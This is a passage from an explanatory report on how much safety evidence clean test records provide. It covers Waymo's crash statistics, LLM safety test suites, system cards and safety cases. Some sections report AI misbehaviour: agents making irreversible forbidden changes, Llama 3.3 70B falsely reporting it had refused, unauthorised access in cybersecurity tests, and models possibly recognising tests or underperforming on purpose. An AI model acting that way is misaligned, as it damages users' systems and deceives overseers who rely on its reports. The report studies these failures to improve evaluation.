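Here λ₀ is the human death rate and λ is the car's true rate. z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance that the test succeeds. For a car that is 20% better than human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles. The report also gives a figure of 5 billion, calculated with z₂ set to zero, which leaves only an even chance of success. Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates.

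Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they require far less driving:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without an event to rule out the human rate | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

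Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that driverless cars were safe, at least in terms of deaths and injuries. They suggested adding simulation and pilot studies, and writing regulations that could change as evidence came in.

The largest mileages are needed when the improvement over human drivers is small. By an exact calculation, a car with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers would have an 87% chance of passing a test of about 580 million miles that allows up to two deaths. That is still a lot of driving, but it is about a twentieth of 11 billion miles.

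### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's project, now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to a company statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below follow from its published rates and differences:

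| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The 95% reduction is based on only three serious crashes, so chance alone gives it a range of about 85% to 99%. The crash count could also be too low, because Waymo takes severity from police reports and marks a case as unknown when it can't get the report in time. If three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%. Either way, the cars have had far fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts.

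The total of 271.3 million miles is close to RAND's 275 million, but it doesn't settle the question of deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries, so the total isn't a count of death-free miles. RAND's benchmark also covers freeways and country roads, and Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths.

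Waymo cites a simulation of human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is decent evidence that the software doesn't repeat the mistakes that kill people now. But it is weak evidence about any new mistakes the software might make, because the simulation included only crashes that humans had caused.

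### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's crash figures count its own vehicles, so the human benchmark has to count vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing American crashes by American miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

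Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then makes two adjustments. The first raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, to allow for those that nobody reports to the police. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes involving serious injuries or airbags, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

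The second adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. The city's average is 3.6. If robotaxis do four-fifths of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 8.4, because human drivers would crash at that rate if they drove in the same places. Waymo makes this adjustment using small areas of each city. It can't do the same for the time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages.

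Waymo calculates confidence intervals for the percentage reductions using a version of the Clopper-Pearson method. If two fleets had equal crash rates and one drove a tenth of their combined miles, each crash would have a one-in-ten chance of belonging to that fleet. The fleet's actual share of the crashes shows which differences in crash rate are plausible. Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's much smaller number of crashes. The intervals account only for chance, not for a mistake in the benchmark, which would shift the whole result.

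### Three cities with no serious crash

Waymo's table shows 100% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where it has had none. The same percentage appears for all three, although the amount of driving behind it differs by a factor of almost eight. The upper confidence bounds for a clean record show what difference that makes:

| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes expected from human drivers | Human benchmark per million miles | One-sided 95% bound | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
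|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.142 | 0.175 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

In Los Angeles, even the highest plausible rate of serious crashes for driverless cars is about a third of the rate for human drivers. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would have had about a 0.004% chance of driving as far as they did there without a serious crash.

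Austin is a borderline case. The one-sided bound is below the benchmark, but the two-sided interval, which Waymo uses, just reaches it. The published benchmark of 0.17 is rounded and could be anywhere from 0.165 to 0.175, so the two-sided result at best falls just short of showing a crash rate below the benchmark. Cars with the human crash rate would have had about a 3% chance of a clean record in Austin. That is fairly good evidence for one city, but weaker when five cities are being checked.

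Atlanta's record doesn't rule out a serious-crash rate equal to that of human drivers, or even one and a half times as high. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of getting this far without a serious crash. The cars would need to drive about 13.6 million miles without a serious crash for the one-sided upper bound on their rate to fall to the human benchmark, or 16.8 million for the upper end of the two-sided interval to do so.

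Waymo left the Atlanta comparison out of an earlier version of its data page because the mileage was too limited for statistical significance. Waymo (2026) included the city for the first time in June, with data up to March. The company's statement, as quoted by CleanTechnica, gave both the expected number of serious crashes in Atlanta (about 1.2) and the observed number (zero). This is much more informative than "100% fewer" because readers can see that one crash would have removed most of the difference.

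The evidence on milder crashes in Atlanta is better. Waymo has had about seven crashes with any injury there, and human drivers would have had about 56. Applying this result to serious crashes means assuming that Waymo's injury crashes are as likely to be serious as human drivers' are. They seem less likely to be serious across all five cities, where about 1.6% of them were, compared with 5.7% in the human benchmark. But the 1.6% is based on just three serious crashes, so it is a weak basis for a forecast in any one city.

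### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, has done an outside check. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human-driven miles, again excluding freeways.

Their main problem was that companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. They read the companies' description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes were missing. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted the "maybe" cases as crashes. For Waymo's driverless cars, 64 of 372 incidents qualified, or 1.28 per million miles. The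 rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

The result depends on these judgements, but many of them would have to be wrong to reverse it. Waymo would match the human rate if 139 of the 308 excluded incidents, or 45%, should have been counted. Police involvement is a rough way to check the exclusions, and the police were involved in 16% of the incidents that the researchers excluded across all companies. If 16% of Waymo's excluded incidents should have been counted, the reduction would shrink from 68% to about 44%.

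The difference from human drivers varied widely between cities. The study gives the rates, and the intervals here are exact Poisson ones that treat the human rate as known:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
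| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | −87% to +274% |

Two crashes in Austin are compatible with anything from an eighth of the human crash rate to almost four times it, so the study provides very little evidence about Waymo's safety there. The headline of Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* nonetheless treats the city as an exception. Waymo's longer record in Austin, up to June 2026, has 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

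The low figure for San Francisco needs a different explanation. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. If the surrounding area is quieter, the comparison understates Waymo's safety.

### Who chooses the benchmark?

Critics can reasonably worry about a company picking the standard for its own cars, and the IIHS study lets us check how much this matters. Waymo's human benchmark for crashes with any injury is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Without the correction for unreported crashes, these rates fall to about 1.33 and 1.69, almost exactly what Teoh and colleagues found (1.33 and 1.73).

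In San Francisco, by contrast, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, or 4.56 without the correction, while Teoh and colleagues have 1.27. Most of the gap probably comes from the area covered and from Waymo's weighting by location, though the years also differ. Waymo's approach is better in principle because it compares drivers in the same places. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the crashes expected in Waymo's comparison, so the benchmark there has a large effect on the totals.

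If the whole remaining gap were an error in Waymo's favour, and it affected serious crashes equally, correcting it would lower the overall reduction from 82% to about 71% for crashes with any injury, and from 95% to 91% for serious ones. The exact percentages are therefore open to dispute, but Waymo's rates for both kinds of crash would still be lower.

A second complaint is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans "does not mean" that a driverless car is safe. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody publishes mileage for sober, attentive drivers alone. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Even if removing drunk drivers cut the benchmark for serious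 crashes by 41%, Waymo would still have had 91% fewer serious crashes than that lower benchmark.

Empty cars are another possible source of bias. In the IIHS study, the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the company's 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo answers that its injury figures include pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Since airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes, empty seats can't explain most of the difference.

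These results apply only to Waymo. Companies have to report their crashes, but not how far their cars have driven. Waymo's former rival Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that met the IIHS standard, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that is a lot for the distance its cars drove.

### Pooled versions

Waymo drove the 271.3 million miles using many software releases and more than one generation of hardware, so the older miles may not reflect how its current cars drive. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, that splitting them up would weaken the statistics, and that studies of features such as automatic braking also pool different designs. It says it tests each new version against separate acceptance criteria before release.

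The first point is largely right, since the total grew by about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. But a bad update is slow to show up in a pooled record. Suppose an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers for a week. In the roughly 4 million miles driven that week, we would expect less than one serious crash, and the overall reduction would slip from 95% to about 93%, too small a change for anyone to notice from the total.

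Waymo now drives enough to test some software versions separately. The human benchmark is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a version would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to rule out a rate that high. The fleet covers that distance in less than four weeks, if every car runs the same version throughout. A comparable test for deaths, using RAND's benchmark, would take more than a year, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software by then.

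A new version has no record when it is released, and neither did the service when it began. In 2020, the year Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, its cars drove 74,000 miles there without a human driver, according to Teoh and colleagues. Human drivers would be expected to have fewer than 0.01 serious crashes over that distance. Almost all of the evidence in the crash record comes from after the launch, so the decision to launch had to rest on other evidence, such as supervised driving and simulation.

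### Missing roads and uneven averages

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets only. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison and plans to add one when it has more. This is a large gap, since 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data happened on freeways and interstates. None of the cities gets much snow, either. The record therefore can't support approval for freeways or Chicago winters without an assumption about how driving in those conditions compares with the driving already recorded.

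Even on surface streets, the average combines quite different results. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in rear-end collisions. In the IIHS study, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind in 13 cases, and Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front in two.

Waymo's figures for pedestrians and cyclists are reassuring. Its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians and 9 with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 93 and 65. In the IIHS study, which covered a shorter record, the rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but that was based on only three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to almost four times as high. A regulator who sets separate limits for each group of road users, as Koopman recommends, would have needed the longer record.

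### Recalls despite good averages

Waymo has also recalled its cars several times over particular kinds of behaviour. For a driverless car, a recall usually means a software change or a restriction on where the car may go. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) lists earlier recalls for low-speed collisions with chains and gates, illegal behaviour around school buses, and driving into flooded roads.

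The recall of June 2026 followed 13 incidents in which cars entered closed construction areas on freeways, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* In Phoenix the cars drove past signs marking the ramps as closed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

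Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the problem came back, with 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. The California Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. A second recall on the same day dealt with cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers directed them by hand. Waymo had already fixed that fault, but at the end of November it was still working on the closed-lane fault.

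Waymo tends to answer such criticism with its overall record. When it announced the school bus recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, but accepted that high standards meant recognising when the cars' behaviour fell short (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, goes further, arguing in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles and not by "a single viral video".

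That is good advice for deciding whether robotaxis make a city's streets safer overall, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether to allow them on a freeway with roadworks. Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, so none of these incidents could have affected it. On any road, a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child adds nothing to the crash count. The cars also share software, so a fault that causes one to enter a closed lane can cause others to do the same. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three entered the same closure on Highway 101.

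Waymo stresses that the 11 incidents involved no collisions or injuries, but 11 trials is a very small sample. The 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision each time a car enters a closed lane is 24%, and it is higher if the three cars on Highway 101 count as one trial. It would be more useful to know how often the cars enter closed lanes when they encounter them, but Waymo's safety data measure exposure in miles, which can't be converted into encounters with closures.

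## What do clean safety tests of language models establish?

Nearly all of Waymo's crash record comes from cars already in service, but language model developers want evidence before release. They get much of it from *test suites*, fixed sets of prompts often designed to draw out harmful answers. If a model refuses every prompt, its developer has a clean record of a few hundred trials. The strength of that evidence depends on how rare the harm is and how consistently the model answers the same prompt.

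### What 520 clean answers rule out

Kaur calculated the upper bound on a model's failure rate for a perfect result on each of eight widely used test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. If a model gives no harmful output on AdvBench's 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. At that rate, a million requests would produce about 5,700 harmful outputs.

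The bound applies only to requests like the ones in AdvBench, which all ask for something harmful. Suppose only one request in 1,000 asks for something harmful, and the model never causes harm when it answers the others. A million requests would then include 1,000 harmful ones, and the bound would allow about six harmful outputs.

Kaur's figures for the chance that a model gets through a suite without a harmful output show how much depends on the true rate:

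| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts (AdvBench) | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times on AdvBench, so a clean result is good evidence against that rate. A model that fails 0.01% of the time has an expected 0.05 failures, so it would almost always pass. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. Ruling out 0.01% would take about 30,000.

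Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the most an evaluator could practically run. Kim and colleagues ran about that many versions of each of their maths problems, so computing power may not be the main obstacle. Writing 100,000 unrelated harmful requests and judging the replies is much harder.

A test suite that is large enough to certify one model can be too small to compare two models. In Kaur's simulations, a comparison using AdvBench detected a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% only 23% of the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it required about 3,700 prompts per model. A developer whose model has no failures on AdvBench can claim a failure rate below 1% on prompts of that kind, but will struggle to show that a new model has half the failure rate of the last one.

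The audit has limits. Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and didn't run the suites on any model. The failure rates come from published estimates, which Kaur calls sparse. The 0.57% bound doesn't depend on these estimates, but judging whether a suite is adequate does, because it requires deciding whether the harm occurs closer to 1% of the time or 0.01%. Two of the suites measure something other than how often a model responds harmfully. XSTest's 250 safe prompts check for needless refusals, and SafetyBench, the longest suite, consists of multiple-choice questions. The calculations also treat every prompt as independent, which overstates the evidence from suites with many rephrased requests.

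### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Suppose that one of the 520 prompts does produce a harmful output. Kaur compares the weight of that result with the weight of a clean one, assuming again that a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one. Starting from even odds, the chance that the model is unsafe becomes:

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | After a clean result | After one failure |
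|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% |

In the first row, the unsafe model should fail about five times and the safe one two or three times, so exactly one failure is evidence that the model is safe, and a clean result is stronger evidence. In the last row, both models would nearly always pass, so a clean result barely changes the odds that the model is unsafe, while a failure almost doubles them. The two results are equally strong evidence when the unsafe model fails about 0.13% of the time. Below that rate, a failure is stronger evidence than a clean result.

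A failure can at most double the odds that the model is unsafe in this comparison, because the safe model fails half as often as the unsafe one. For catastrophic harms, a regulator would probably want a bigger gap between the two failure rates. If a safe model had to fail a hundred times less often, one failure at the 0.1% rate would multiply the odds by about 60, while a clean result would divide them by only 1.7. Kaur's table therefore probably understates how much a single failure matters for the worst harms.

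The imbalance between clean trials and failures as evidence is greatest for the claim that a model cannot do something at all. No number of clean trials can prove that claim, but one reproducible failure refutes it.

### Claims that a capability is absent

Developers do make similar claims, for example that a model can't give a novice real help with a weapon. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi note that current tests readily show that a model can do something, but rarely give rigorous evidence that it can't do it at the rates that matter for policy. They applied their statistical test to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that had reported a dangerous capability as absent had too few trials for the thresholds implied by their own policy claims.

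The acceptable success rate per attempt may have to be low because a person who fails can try again. Suppose testers make 50 independent attempts to get a working set of dangerous instructions and never succeed. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 5.8% per attempt. At that rate, which is compatible with the test result, someone who kept trying and could recognise a correct answer would have a better than even chance of success within 12 attempts.

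Studies that compare people working with and without a model have a similar weakness when they report "no significant difference". If 10 of 50 people complete a dangerous task with the model's help and 6 of 50 complete it without, the difference is not statistically significant, yet the data are compatible with the model raising the success rate by 20 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests instead, in which researchers set the largest increase they would tolerate in advance and may report safety only if the upper bound on the increase falls below it.

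### One run per task

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same task can go well on one run and badly on the next. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how much this matters for agents that can change a company's records. Nine models attempted 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT systems, and the project totalled 2,128 runs. Each run began with a fresh copy of the database. Afterwards, a program compared the database with its starting state and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task. A wrong but authorised change counted only as a failed task.

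In the main task, an agent had to wait for an advisory board's approval before it made a change. Claude Opus 4.6, now an older Anthropic model, did damage in 5 of 32 runs. An auditor who ran the task once would have had an 84% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The auditor would need about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing damage at least once, but this estimate is imprecise because it rests on only five damaging runs. The 95% interval for the damage rate is 5% to 33%, so the auditor might need as few as 8 runs or as many as 55.

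No model did damage on every run of any task. Across 13 pairs of model and task that had shown damage during development, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time on average. For three models that Khurdi held back until the test rules were fixed, the average was 57.5%, based on only five pairs. Neither average includes the Claude runs, because Khurdi had classed them as exploratory beforehand.

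These averages don't measure how often agents do damage in ordinary work. Khurdi wrote the tasks to make damage frequent and intermittent, since the question couldn't have been answered with tasks that never led to damage. Khurdi also concludes that audits before release cannot certify an agent, and that a check should run whenever an agent is about to commit an irreversible change. The check is a good idea, but the conclusion about audits goes too far. If an agent completed 299 independent runs of a task without damage, the auditor could rule out a damage rate of 1% or more on that task with 95% confidence.

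Running each task once also gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate over many tasks, but it doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated in a few tasks or spread across all of them. Suppose an agent fails 10 of 1,000 tasks. It might fail those ten every time, in which case the developer can exclude them from the approved situation and the rest is safe. Or it might have a 1% chance of failing each of the 1,000 tasks, in which case excluding the ten would barely lower the failure rate. A second run of all 1,000 would distinguish the two cases, because the agent would fail the same ten tasks again in the first case and a mostly different set in the second.

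Khurdi's runs also show that a reference can miss damage. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but wrote that it had refused. A judge who relied on the transcript would have counted those runs as safe. For the three held-out models, the simulator's own checks passed 18 of the 20 damaging runs of the main task because they covered only the fields that the task was supposed to change.

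### The same prompt, many times

Chat answers to the same prompt also vary. Broadwater (2026, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*) gave four models about 90 risky prompts, first three times each and then up to 100 times each. With three answers per prompt, average safety scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. With up to 100, every model had fewer prompts on which it never failed. Such a drop was almost certain, since the models had more chances to fail on each prompt, but it shows that many prompts that seemed safe after three answers were safe only most of the time.

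Broadwater then converted the failure rates of two models into expected failures per 100,000 requests:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Harmful output or failure to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma fails between 2.5 and 11 times as often as GPT-OSS, depending on how failure is defined. Most of GPT-OSS's failures under the widest definition are gibberish, which is annoying but rarely dangerous. The 9,000 answers behind each column come from only 90 prompts, so they are much better evidence of how the models behave on those prompts than on new ones.

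In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) used more prompts and fewer repetitions. Four fairly small models answered 876 harmful requests 20 times each, at four settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. Some of that variation came from the judge, and much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text. In a closer look at one model, 89% of the copyright prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

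A single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the combined verdict of the repeated answers 92.5% of the time. The rate was 98.7% at the lowest temperature and 90.3% at the highest, so Larsen recommends taking more samples at higher temperatures. But a combined verdict is also a measure of agreement, and it can hide failures. One request for harmful instructions got 3 refusals, 9 partly helpful answers and 8 fully helpful ones. No single label describes all 20 answers, and the 8 fully helpful ones matter more to a certifier than the most common label.

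The strongest current models are inconsistent even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

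Some of the fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will be right on all four of four independent tries only 89% of the time. The lower figure is still the relevant one for a system that repeats a task all day without a person checking. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one recent model had got wrong, so the figure isn't a rate for easy questions in general. It also isn't a rate of safety failures, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception and a mistake such as miscounting mugs is harmless.

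### What system cards report

Developers publish their safety results in *system cards*, documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and risks. To interpret a clean result and calculate the bound, a reader needs the number of trials, the unit, the number of answers per prompt and the definition of a failure. In a preliminary review of nine documents published from 2023 to 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to judge how closely related the trials were. Kaur proposes a reporting form with 22 entries for each type of harm, but reporting just the four facts above would be a large improvement.

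More recent cards still express their main conclusions in words. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk from automated AI research as "low" and describes results on the standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with the previous model. For Fable 5.1, it reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" (a very serious way round the safeguards). The summary gives no number of trials for any of these judgements.

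In the jailbreak result, each trial is a whole campaign, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many campaigns were run. If ten independent teams tried and failed, up to 26% of similar teams might still succeed, at 95% confidence. If 100 tried and failed, that upper bound would be 3%.

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so test results for one don't automatically apply to the other. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos, which has the more permissive safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. For misuse in those fields, a clean result on Mythos should also hold for Fable, but Fable's filters might prevent a failure seen on Mythos.

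Anthropic released version 5.2 of both models in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section commentary, describes the new card's treatment of alignment risk as an update to the earlier assessment. Updating saves work, but it makes the new verdict depend partly on evidence about older models. Mowshowitz also objects strongly to the card's account of one risk from autonomous AI. Such disputes are hard to settle when a card gives its verdict as a word, because critics have no count to recalculate.

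Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* covers eight developers. It found the methods and results of many biological tests very opaque and suggested that the developers may want to avoid spreading hazardous information. That is a good reason to withhold prompts and answers, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of trials and failures, which would help an attacker very little.

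Even complete counts don't by themselves show that a model is safe. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a forum post about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, says that models often do well on tests of dangerous skills, but the companies usually don't explain why such results indicate safety. It also argues that the companies don't draw out their models' full abilities, so true capabilities are higher than reported.

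### Why developers rely on other evidence

Developers have reason not to base a release decision on failure counts alone, because some safety questions concern a model's ability more than how often it fails. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A failure rate over 520 prompts wouldn't measure that ability, because a model may have or lack the relevant knowledge regardless of how often it refuses.

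Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve. Epoch AI found that the public biology benchmarks most developers use had quickly become saturated, meaning that models score near the top, and that it was hard to say what this implied for real weapons work. Experts can adapt their questions to the model they are testing. Kaur's calculations support using such experts for rare harms, provided that their method rarely succeeds against safe models. If a method breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence of safety than one failed campaign by a method that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones.

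Outside testers can check the developer's judgement. Anthropic reports that its low rating for automated AI research was consistent with the findings of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws on four kinds of support in assessing the risk that a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how the current models were trained, and direct assessment of their behaviour. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. That would weaken the direct assessment most, so it makes sense to have the other three, though they provide less evidence about the particular model being released.

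Real incidents can change a safety judgement more than a long series of clean tests. In the September system card, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. These presumably include the four cases of unauthorised access it had found in its records of such tests. Four cases are a tiny share of more than a hundred thousand transcripts, but this harm was supposed to be extremely rare, and for such harms Kaur's comparison also gives failures more weight than clean trials.

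The UK's AI Security Institute asks developers who argue that a model is incapable of serious harm to explain why their tests were sufficient, for instance by showing that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. It also says confidence in such an argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. Anthropic's decision on biological weapons follows similar reasoning. The company judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher threshold, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

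## How do safety cases justify the risk they accept?

When a release decision rests on several kinds of evidence, engineers combine them in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, evidence for the claims, and arguments that explain why the evidence is enough. For example, a claim might be that a car stops for pedestrians on crossings, and the evidence might be 5,000 simulated crossings. The argument would have to explain why the simulator is realistic and why 5,000 runs are enough.

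HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for the UK Department for Transport, recommends this approach for low-speed driverless vehicles because the technology was changing too fast for a fixed approval test and there was no standard method for assessing it. The manufacturer would choose how to show that its vehicle is safe, and the regulator would look for flaws in the argument.

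### From "acceptably safe" to a test record

A safety case for Utah's prescription assistant would start with a broad claim and break it into narrower ones until each could rest on evidence. This sketch uses the invented costs from earlier, which gave a tolerated failure rate of one in 2,000:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The assistant is acceptably safe when it renews the listed drugs without review | The four claims below, and an argument that they leave out nothing important |
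| One bad renewal in 2,000 is tolerable | An estimate of benefits and harms, and a principle for weighing them |
| The true failure rate is below one in 2,000 | About 6,000 independent trials with no failure (95% confidence) |
| The trials resemble real use, and reviewers recognise failures | A comparison of the two mixes of cases, and a test with planted bad renewals |
| Someone would notice a rise in failures and stop the renewals | Continued sampling, and the power to withdraw approval |

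The upper confidence bound supports only the third claim, and that support depends on the fourth. If the planted renewals showed that reviewers catch 70% of failures, supporting the third claim would take about 8,600 clean trials. No number of trials can support the second claim, because it concerns how much harm people should accept.

HORIBA MIRA proposes two safety cases, the manufacturer's for the vehicle and the operator's for the particular place where it will run. Tests in Greenwich and Coventry would not justify approval for a route in Milton Keynes on which the vehicle had never driven. HORIBA MIRA also recommends that testers count failures that happened to do no harm, such as failing to detect a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement, because this gives more information per test than counting collisions. The combined evidence gives a level of confidence that the vehicle is safe,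 and policymakers then have to decide whether that is "certain enough".

The company writes the safety case for its own product, which is an obvious weakness. Waymo gives the job to certified safety experts who don't run the safety methods they describe, and has another internal reviewer check for bias. They also look for *defeaters*, reasons why a claim could be false even though the evidence for it looks good. This is better than letting engineers assess their own work, but all of these people still report to Waymo.

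### Fixed numerical targets

Some industries settle the tolerated rate by writing down a number. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, collected such targets from many fields. The last column here applies the rule of three to a selection of them:

| Field | Event | Highest tolerated rate | Clean record needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civil aviation | Failure that would normally destroy the aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours |
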